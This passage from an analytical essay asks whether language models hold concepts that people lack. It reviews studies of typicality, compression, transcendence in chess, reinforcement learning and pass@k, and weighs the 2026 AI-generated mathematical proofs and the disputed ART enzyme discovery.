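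Agreement about typicality was much weaker. The researchers measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category name. "Robin", for example, should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress their categories more than people do. Their score for a grouping is

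L = bits + β × spread.

The first term measures how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. For N items, it equals log₂N minus the average of log₂n, where n is the size of each item's group. The spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The researchers set β to 1. Lower scores are better, and the k-means groups always scored lower than the human categories.

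However, this comparison favours the models' groups. Human categories have no coordinates, so their spread has to be measured with a model's vectors, and k-means looks for groups with a small spread in those same vectors. Suppose a model places five animals on a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, bat at 2, cow at 9 and horse at 10.

| Grouping | Bits | Spread | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: robin and sparrow; bat, cow and horse | 0.97 | 7.7 | 8.67 |
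| k-means: robin, sparrow and bat; cow and horse | 0.97 | 0.5 | 1.47 |

The k-means grouping scores much higher because it puts the bat with the birds. The model may still answer correctly when asked whether a bat is a mammal, and use other numbers in the vector to represent that fact. So a lower score doesn't show that the model has a different concept of a bird or a mammal.

The typicality result also depends on method. The main figures use static embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before it processes any context. Xu's team gave the model a description first and found that its representations captured many fine gradations, such as the relative speeds of animals. The two studies measured different gradations, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a researcher who used only static embeddings could easily conclude that a model's concept lacks fine gradations when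 the measurement had missed them.

### A new concept or a poor copy?

When a model's judgements differ from people's, it may have an imperfect version of a human concept. The evidence on colour fits this explanation well. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, since their readers already know. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people blind from birth also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour. The test may have added to the gap, because people saw pictures of the objects while the model had only verbal descriptions.

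Xu's team found the gap by trying to predict a map of human similarity judgements from the model's representations. The parts they couldn't predict well are things that people represent and the model doesn't, or represents badly. In terms of the earlier diagram, this is a search for H − M. A search for new concepts would have to do the reverse, predicting the model's representations from human judgements and examining what was left over. The remainder would contain any new concepts, but also noise and everything the judgements didn't cover, such as how each word is spelled.

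The same study's brain scans suggest that some of the remainder would probably be familiar to people. The researchers used the model's representations to predict people's brain activity as they looked at pictures of the objects. The representations explained a small amount of activity that the map of human judgements couldn't, mostly in areas that process higher-level visual features. So a filter that used only people's similarity judgements could wrongly flag some of the information in the model's representations as new, even though it is related to activity in people's brains.

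A mismatch can also come from specialist knowledge. Most people would probably pick the cat as the odd one out from a mushroom, a lettuce and a cat. A model might pick the lettuce, and a biologist could defend that choice because fungi are more closely related to animals than to plants. A researcher who didn't ask biologists might take the model's choice for a mistake or a novel concept.

Comparing weaker and stronger models can help distinguish a poor copy of a human concept from a new concept. If a mismatch with people comes from poor copying, it should shrink as models improve. Christiansen and colleagues generally found that larger models were closer to people, and in Xu's study LLaMA3-70B came closer to human judgements when it had more examples in the prompt. A useful new concept would be more likely to persist in better models, and it should help them with some task. Shani and colleagues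 found no correlation between a model's compression score and its results on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, so there is no sign that the extra compression is useful.

BERT-large's success shows that newer and larger models don't always match people better. But BERT was trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas most current models are trained to predict the next word from the text before it. This difference in training, rather than any new concepts, could explain the result.

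The mismatches in these studies look more like poor copies of human concepts, or faults in the measurement, than new concepts. The studies also tested familiar categories such as birds, furniture and fruit. People have sorted these for a very long time, so a model that learned about them from text is unlikely to have formed a concept that everyone missed. The results leave open what a model might represent about proofs or protein chemistry, where few people could supply the judgements needed for comparison.

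This kind of comparison also gives one score to a whole set of representations, whereas a novelty filter has to judge one candidate at a time. A researcher could adapt it by showing people two passages that strongly activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asking them to pick the odd one out. If people reliably pick the right passage, they probably already have the concept or can form it on the spot. If they can't, the concept might be new, but the feature might also have no coherent meaning.

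The table sets the three baselines against the senses of "novel" from earlier.

| Sense of "novel" | List of names | Corpus search | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word for it | Partly, since the list may leave out an existing word | Partly, since it can find a word only if the researcher thinks of it | No, because people can group things they have no word for |
| Never written down | No | Partly, since it can miss paraphrases | No |
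| In print only as separate pieces | No | Partly, by finding documents that mention both pieces | No |
| Known to some experts but not most | Only with separate lists for experts and others | Partly, by searching specialist and general texts separately | Yes, if experts and others both take part |
| Used without being stated | No | Partly, if the pattern shows in word counts | Yes, if the task depends on the concept |
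| Unknown to everyone | No | No | No |
| Beyond what people can learn | No | No | No, because the test doesn't involve teaching |

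## Are superhuman concepts rarer in models trained on human text?

Superhuman concepts are probably rarer in models that have only been pretrained on human text, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody seems to have counted them in a language model, and there is no good count for AlphaZero either, because the candidates that passed Schut's filters may include familiar ideas. The case for rarity therefore rests on what each kind of training rewards and on experiments that test whether a model can outperform the people it learned from.

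"Rarer" here means a smaller share of the model's concepts. A language model learns about law, medicine and cooking as well as chess, so superhuman concepts could make up a smaller share of its concepts than of AlphaZero's and still be more numerous.

### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining penalizes a model less the more probability it gives to the token that comes next, so a concept is worth learning if it helps the model predict that token. Human concepts help on almost every page, because writers use them to choose their words.

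Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept of politeness makes the average token 0.01 bits easier to predict. A concept of some disease mechanism that no doctor has noticed saves five bits, but only on one token in ten million. Its average saving is 0.0000005 bits per token, which is 20,000 times smaller. Training favours the changes that reduce the average penalty most, so the model will probably learn the politeness concept long before the disease concept. A model with limited capacity may never learn the disease concept.

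AlphaZero's training did not favor human ideas in this way. It reinforced any concept that helped win games, whether or not people already had it. This difference is the main reason to expect a smaller share of superhuman concepts in language models, though it can't rule them out.

### Do the theorems prove more?

Two theoretical papers seem to support a stronger claim, that predicting text leads a model to the human concepts behind it. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden variables c generate both a context x and the next token y:

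p(x, y) = Σ p(c) p(x | c) p(y | c),

where the sum runs over every possible combination of the variables' values. One variable might be the language of the text and another its topic. They prove that, under certain conditions, the activations in the model's last layer are approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b.

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the possible combinations, A is a fixed table of weights and b is a constant. Each activation is a weighted sum of the log probabilities of the combinations, given the context.

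For example, suppose the only hidden variable is whether a text is in French or English. After "Le chat", the probabilities of French and English might be 0.98 and 0.02. Their natural logarithms are about −0.02 and −3.91, so an activation that weights them by 1 and −1 would be 3.89. After "The cat", the probabilities would be reversed and the activation would be −3.89. The layer would therefore have a direction for French, as the linearity assumption predicts.

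The approximation requires the text to reveal the hidden variables almost completely. It also requires a varied set of possible next tokens that are about equally informative about those variables. A pair such as "le" and "the" would break the equal-informativeness condition, but the condition only has to hold for a chosen set of tokens. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for each variable separately, whereas the 2025 theorem covers only combinations of variables.

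Both papers assume, rather than prove, that the concepts are human-interpretable. The 2026 paper defines a concept as a hidden variable whose values each correspond to a "human-interpretable semantic attribute", and the 2025 paper also treats human-interpretable concepts as the hidden variables. But none of the theorem's conditions mentions people. If an unnoticed disease mechanism helped determine what doctors wrote in their case reports, it could also be one of the variables, and the theorem would apply to it in the same way. In the 2025 paper's simulation, the hidden variables were random binary numbers with no meaning, and a model trained by prediction still represented them well enough for a linear classifier to read them off.

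The equation also requires c to contain everything that links the context to the next token. If a letter gives a phone number twice, c has to include the number, or the first mention couldn't help predict the second. Many of the hidden variables would therefore be unlike what people usually call concepts.

The 2025 theorem also doesn't determine how to divide the hidden variables into concepts. Suppose each text is about either sport or politics and expresses either praise or blame. A person would use two concepts, topic and tone. But one could replace tone with a strange concept that is true of praise for sport and blame for politics, and false otherwise. Both pairs describe the same four combinations with the same probabilities, so the theorem holds equally well for both. The 2026 paper tries to recover the separate variables from the activations. Many solutions fit, so its method favors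 those in which few concepts are active at once. This is reasonable but doesn't guarantee that the concepts are human ones.

The test on real models is weak evidence too. Liu and colleagues used 27 sets of paired examples, where the examples in each pair differed in one concept that people had chosen. For each concept, they computed the difference between the paired activations and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sides apart. Each classifier's direction roughly matched the difference for its own concept and not those for the other concepts. However, they trained the classifiers on the same pairs they used to compute the differences, which made a match likely. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions also tend to be nearly at right angles, so the lack of a match with other concepts is weak evidence. The test also could not find concepts that nobody had chosen.

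If the theorem's conditions hold, a model that predicts text well represents the causes of the text, whatever they are. The theorem doesn't establish how many of those causes are unknown to people.

### Predicting more than the writers knew

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that the ability needed to predict human text is not capped at human level. One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer of "8,051, 83, 97" could have picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model predicting the text from left to right has to factor 8,051 to predict the primes. For large numbers, factoring is much harder than multiplying.

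His other examples include the results sections of scientific papers, which report experiments that researchers often ran because they didn't know what would happen. A model that understood the cause could predict the result better than they could. News stories report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Even predicting a mistake can take more skill than making it, since seeing a trap helps a model predict that a beginner will fall into it.

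Yudkowsky is right that the penalty keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. He goes further and writes that it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking as humans do. Some commenters objected that the lowest possible penalty is a poor guide to what a particular network will achieve. One added that almost any task, including calculating digits of pi, leaves room to improve beyond human ability. These objections bear on how rare superhuman concepts are. In the factoring example, a superhuman method would lower the penalty, but very little text has this form, and a model could do well on nearly everything else without it. A model could also learn that factors of large numbers are unpredictable and spread its probability over many possible answers.

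A model also has access to more text than any person could read. In principle, it could make connections like Swanson's fish-oil link for thousands of subjects. Learning a pattern spread over many reports may reduce prediction error only slightly on each one, but by enough in total for training to favor it. Such connections are the most promising source of new concepts in pretraining, because the text already contains the knowledge they require. Researchers can test whether models make them.

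### Outplaying the players in the training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-style models on human chess games from Lichess, a free chess website, and found that some of the models played better than anyone in their training data. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The researchers never gave them the rules or showed them a board.

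The result depended on temperature, which controls how a model chooses from its own probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option in proportion to its probability, while near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish.

| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 |
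|---|---|
| 1000 | Around 1500 |
| 1300 | Around 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear gain over the players |

Sampling at low temperature works like a vote among the players a model learned from. Suppose players choose the best move in some position 40 per cent of the time and each of six bad moves 10 per cent of the time. A model that copies them perfectly also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, but almost every time at a temperature near 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a perfect copy at temperature 1 can't do better on average than the best player it learned from.

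The gains came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players do reasonably well until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

Voting fails if players agree on the wrong move, which may be why the 1500 model didn't improve. In common positions, the moves in its training games varied less than those in the other two sets. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. If so, 1500-rated players share a weakness that a vote among them can't correct.

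Averaging out errors therefore doesn't require a new concept. In the example, the best move was already the most popular one. But after about the fifteenth move, nearly every position in a chess game is unique, so there are no votes to count. The model has to treat a new position like similar ones it has seen, which does require concepts, though these could be ordinary ones such as being ahead in material. Players might also follow a good pattern only slightly more often than chance, without noticing it. A model at low temperature might then follow the pattern consistently, and the concept would be new in the sense that nobody had stated it.

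Zhang's team write that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise. A rating of 1500 is also modest, since every new Lichess player starts there. The 1000 model outplayed the people in its data, but many ordinary players could beat it.

#### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They tested each with invented facts about fictional people and places, so the models couldn't have learned them beforehand. Simulated experts wrote the training text.

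The first way is to average out errors, as in chess. Each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made up the rest, but a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. This can happen because the right answer is still the most common when 20 experts give it and the other 80 give many different wrong answers.

A model can also rely on whichever expert knows the subject. Here the experts knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in particular areas, and wrote more about what they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfect. If people wrote just as much about subjects they misunderstood, shared mistakes could outnumber the correct answers.

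Finally, a model can combine facts that no single expert knows together. For example, one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows who founded that town, but nobody knows who founded the person's birthplace. Swanson's fish-oil link has the same structure.

The models were much worse at this. A one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34 per cent of the combined questions, compared with a baseline of 20 per cent. Training on more varied wording raised its score to 37 per cent. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it scored over 60 per cent. So a model can learn both facts needed for a discovery and still fail to connect them, especially if it has to do so in its activations rather than in writing. Abreu and colleagues found little benefit from size in their early experiments, though larger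 models may do better.

None of the three ways requires a concept the experts lacked. A combined answer is a new fact, but a single fact is too specific to count as a concept. The researchers note that their framework doesn't cover what they call "skill discovery", the category a superhuman concept would belong to. The experiments therefore show that a model can outperform its sources without superhuman concepts, but leave open whether pretraining can also produce them.

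### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

The rarity argument so far applies to pretraining. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check is closer to AlphaZero's training, because it rewards any method that produces a correct answer. If it gives models new abilities, it could also give them concepts they didn't learn from human text. But if it only makes models use existing abilities more reliably, any superhuman concept in the trained model must have come from pretraining.

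*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92). Large values of k therefore reveal abilities that a model rarely shows.

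With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than their base models. As the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, success with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems, while success within 256 attempts fell.

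Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. Yue's team checked the base model's reasoning by hand on the hardest problems. It had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 school-level word problems they checked, and for five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. The programming results show the same pattern, and passing a program's tests by luck is nearly impossible.

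Yue and colleagues also found that a base model gave fairly high probability to solutions written by its trained version, though they tested only two problems this way. They conclude that this training makes good solutions more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's solutions solved problems that its base model could not.

#### The replies

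One reply, ProRL, argues that longer and carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. Another, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), questions what a falling pass@256 means, because training can make a model's answers more alike and so lose some old solutions even while it learns new ones. The paper tracked a fixed group of problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, and a noticeable fraction became solvable during training. Some of these may not be new abilities, because a base model that could solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts would still fail all 256 about 77 per cent of the time.

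*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports both effects. After standard training, a model could no longer solve 6.3 per cent of the problems its base model could, but newly solved 5.4 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the total would see a small loss and miss the gains.

Model size may also matter. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning builds real ability in small models but mostly makes a 32-billion-parameter model more efficient at finding answers it could already produce. But the larger model scored about 88 per cent on one of the tests, so that test may have been too easy to show much further improvement.

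Studies of the models' internals disagree too. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the models' outputs without reshaping how they represented arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and concludes that training created them from scratch. But the base model might have already had these features and used them for something else. Checking whether they were active on other kinds of text before training would help test this.

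This kind of training seems to sharpen existing abilities more than it adds new ones, but it does seem to add some. Neither finding shows whether the new abilities are superhuman, because the tests used problems with known answers.

#### Why AlphaZero had an easier time

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why training struggles with the hardest problems. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

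advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one of four attempts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and the others about −0.58 each. If all four fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. (The method adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

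This is a serious obstacle to discovering a superhuman concept, because a model is most likely to fail every attempt at the problems that need a concept it lacks. AlphaZero seldom faced this difficulty because it played against itself. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, and every game that wasn't drawn had a winner, so the program could learn from the result. A language model given an unsolved mathematics problem has no opponent to keep the difficulty at its level.

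Cai and colleagues get around the obstacle by asking a teacher model for worked solutions to about 20 problems in each of three rounds, then continuing with reinforcement learning. Their models' average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The new reasoning comes from the teacher, so the method could spread a superhuman concept from one model to another, but some model would have to discover the concept first.

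Sharpening can still matter for superhuman performance. If a base model finds a new proof once in 100,000 attempts, training that makes such proofs common could make that ability useful. The pass@k studies don't address this case, which is closer to the new mathematical results of 2026 discussed in the next section.

### Will human and machine concepts converge?

Some people think the remaining differences between human and machine concepts will eventually disappear. Hewitt and colleagues call this view "automatic convergence" and reject it. Its supporters point out that language models could once barely write a coherent paragraph and can now write poetry and computer code. They argue that the overlap between M and H has grown as models have grown, and that if the trend continues, superhuman concepts should become ever rarer.

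The trend supports only part of that conclusion. When a model learns to write a sonnet, it acquires something that people already had, which reduces H − M, but it needn't lose any concept that people lack. Suppose a small model shares 100 concepts with people and has 10 of its own, while a larger one shares 900 and has 50 of its own. The concepts that people lack make up 9 per cent of the small model's total and only 5 per cent of the larger model's, but the larger model has five times as many.

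Supporters of convergence also cite "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which argues that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. This is odd support, because Sutton's examples include chess and Go programs that improved by depending less on what people knew about the games.

Hewitt's team argue against this for the two reasons mentioned earlier, that models will keep reacting in ways people can't follow and that superhuman machines will widen the gap. The first rests partly on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model makes a strange mistake. These may well persist, but they are weaknesses, not superhuman concepts. The second holds only if the machines use new concepts and not just more computing power. So convergence is unproven, but these reasons don't show that superhuman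 concepts will become common.

### How human is AlphaZero?

The claim that superhuman concepts are rarer in language models also depends on how common they are in AlphaZero, which learned many human chess concepts without seeing human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues found these by training linear models to predict human concepts, including the terms Stockfish uses to evaluate a position, from the network's activations. They also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from simple features such as the number of each kind of piece. The weights for the pieces were close to the values beginners learn, with a queen worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three.

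A model trained without human data can therefore still learn many human concepts when the task favours them, and the contrast with language models may be smaller than it first appears. However, we can't infer from the study what share of AlphaZero's concepts were human, because the researchers mostly looked for concepts they could already label.

One of their results also shows how an ordinary concept could pass for a new one. They examined the positions where their prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest from the real score. In many of these, a player could capture the opponent's queen on the next move. Stockfish's basic evaluation ignores such captures because its search normally accounts for them. Someone who treated Stockfish as the human baseline might have concluded that AlphaZero had a concept people lacked, even though beginners know to check whether a queen can be captured.

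Chess would allow a fairer comparison than one between AlphaZero and a general language model. Researchers could train one network to predict the moves in grandmaster games and another through self-play, then search both for new concepts using the same filters and sets of games. The networks would need to be similar in strength, perhaps by using an early version of the self-taught one, because a stronger player might have more new concepts regardless of how it was trained. If a larger share of the self-taught network's concepts were new, that would be direct evidence that learning from people makes new concepts rarer. Testing whether the new concepts were superhuman would require versions of both networks that could beat the best human players.

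## Do new discoveries by language models show that they hold new concepts?

In 2026, AI companies announced that language models had produced mathematical proofs and a biological finding that, as far as the companies knew, nobody had published before. Even if all these results are correct and new, the models may have reached them using concepts people already had.

Schut and colleagues list three sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. Early chess engines relied on computing power. They used human chess knowledge and beat the best players by examining far more lines of play than a person can. New reasoning may involve only familiar concepts, so anyone asking whether a model holds a new concept has to distinguish new reasoning from new knowledge.

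A result alone can't show which of the three sources produced it. Suppose nobody knew the prime factors of 8,051. One program might divide it by each prime in turn until the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly. Another might rewrite 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and apply the school rule that a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). A third might use some property of numbers that no mathematician has noticed. All three would give 83 × 97.

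Knowing how the program ran can rule out some methods. If it had time for only five divisions, it can't have tried 23 primes. But to tell whether it used the school rule or the unknown property, a researcher would have to find out what it was computing.

### How far people have checked the October proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises the claims as full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

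OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the share of main results with a computer-checkable proof was still about 42 per cent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

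The computer-checkable proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Lean doesn't check whether an idea is new. It also can't check that the statement it verifies is the one mathematicians cared about, and according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed this for the release as a whole as of 10 October.

A Lean proof can differ from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Anyone who reads the paper to learn the model's idea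 may therefore be studying a different argument from the one Lean verified.

### Did computing power produce them?

The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most intensive chatbot setting. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars in computing. So OpenAI produced most of these proofs without enormous amounts of computing.

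But three hours is a lot of work by human standards. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that it amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens. Even a million tokens is about 750,000 words, or seven or eight novels, and few mathematicians write that much while working on one problem. The model could have tried a great many combinations of known methods.

The kind of result also matters. Leech and colleagues count 78 of the 372 as counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. A search can sometimes find a counterexample without much theory. Most of the others are general proofs, which are harder to find by trying cases, though a model can also search through possible arguments.

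The model solved only about 9 per cent of the problems, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the ones it couldn't solve. If experts judged that existing methods were enough for the solved problems but not for the unsolved ones, new concepts would be a less likely explanation for the model's successes.

### New ideas or familiar tools?

Some of the best evidence on this comes from ten earlier results, which OpenAI announced in August and attributed to its model Astra. One concerns groups, which are sets of objects with a rule for combining them, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way, and Astra proved that at least one group is an exception.

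The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he studied it closely. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that he and his colleagues traced the key step to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Both judgements can be right, because nobody had combined the two ideas before. Swanson's fish-oil link was new in the same way. Another of the ten, about how tightly balls can fit together in a thousand or more dimensions, relied on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. Both proofs looked less original after specialists compared them with the literature.

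A rival company's model could also find some of these proofs. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours using a model that was already public. Marcus suggests that OpenAI's real advance may have been finding problems that suit this kind of search. Alpöge did have a large hint, because he knew which problems a model could solve. Both models could have learned the same new concept, but a simpler explanation is that both had access to known methods.

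The most discussed result in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians knew that the real part must lie between 0 and 1, but had excluded only narrowing slivers at the edges of that range. The model's 199-page paper proves that the real part is never above 7/8 and, by symmetry, never below 1/8. There is also a Lean proof, and its statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, so there is little room for mistranslation.

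Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving this result without proving the full hypothesis. Yet their own note on the proof's originality begins "nothing much?" The proof does contain a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers by removing those with unwanted factors, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. If that description is fair, most of the proof's parts are old, and the surprise is what they achieve in combination.

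Another proof concerns whether any algorithm can always decide if an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They tried to extend that result to fractions by using a particular kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody succeeded. The model's proof does not need such a definition. If the proof is correct, this looks like a new way of reasoning, but the proof depends on two other results from the release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

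The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more impressed. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he refers to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 results and has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with them once they understood them. He may be right, but he wrote this three days after the release, when nobody could have studied all the results. Some may take a long time to understand. Infobae reports that one specialist couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Such a paper may contain an unfamiliar concept, or it may just be badly written. Outsiders also can't judge the ideas in a 1,147-page proof about a theory in particle physics, which OpenAI announced on 26 October but has withheld while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

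A clever idea also isn't necessarily a concept, because it may work only once. Évariste Galois used the concept of a group in the early 1830s to explain why some equations can't be solved by a general formula, and scientists later used it to classify crystals and particles. Marcus notes that the mathematician Terence Tao similarly distinguishes solving open problems from building theory. In August, Marcus saw no evidence that Astra could build theory.

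If other people reuse ideas from a model's discovery, that would be a good sign that the model holds a new concept. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that one of its models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and that the work had already inspired further developments. This suggests people could learn something general from the proof, though it might have been a known method applied where it hadn't been used before.

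### The dispute over an enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a biological discovery that Claude made with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART, and its function is still unknown.

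Computing power and familiar concepts could explain this result. Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months, which implies that a person could have done it. The clue was also familiar. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA, according to Anthropic's post, and the agent noticed a similar pattern elsewhere.

It is less clear how much of the discovery was new. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein. A few days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he told reporters that his team had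 been sharing its research with Claude and that the discovery matched their work. In Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek*, he said his team had studied ART and related molecules for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. The team had not published its findings.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to such records. The first claim doesn't contradict Mestre, because his findings were unpublished. ART can be new relative to the published record even if a laboratory in Copenhagen already knew about it.

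If Anthropic's account is right, the agents found ART independently, so the discovery was new to Claude (P-creative, in Boden's terms) even if Mestre's team had made it first. But if the team's conversations had somehow reached the model, the agents might have been following a lead from people. An outsider would need the training data and the agents' exact instructions to settle this. The exact wording matters because "look for unusual enzymes" and "look for enzymes beside repeated DNA" are both high-level direction, but the second gives away most of the idea.

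The mathematical results raise the same questions. Infobae reports that two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI has published prompts for only ten of the October proofs, although an advisory group of mathematicians had urged companies to disclose their prompts. A problem considered open may also have an old solution. Scientific American describes how two mathematicians used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine of Erdős's problems that a website listed as unsolved.

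### From a new output to a new concept

A finished proof leaves out most of the work that led to it. The model may have used an unfamiliar concept to decide which methods to combine, then written a proof that mentions only the methods. Experts could recognise every step and still miss the concept. For the October proofs, the ten published summaries of the model's attempts are too few and too compressed to show how it usually makes such choices.

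Conversely, a model's paper may contain a new concept that the model doesn't hold in a form it can use across many inputs. The model may define a new object on page 3 of its working and use it on page 40. Its parameters don't change while it works, so a new session starts without that definition unless someone supplies the text or the model invents it again. ART may be an example. Biologists can apply this category to many genomes, but Claude's agents may have assembled it in their notes from familiar parts.

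To connect a result to something inside the model, researchers would have to show that the model needed it to produce the result. Suppose they find a direction that is strongly active just before the key step of a new proof. They could give the model the proof up to that point, let it continue, say, 100 times, and then do the same with the direction removed from its activations.

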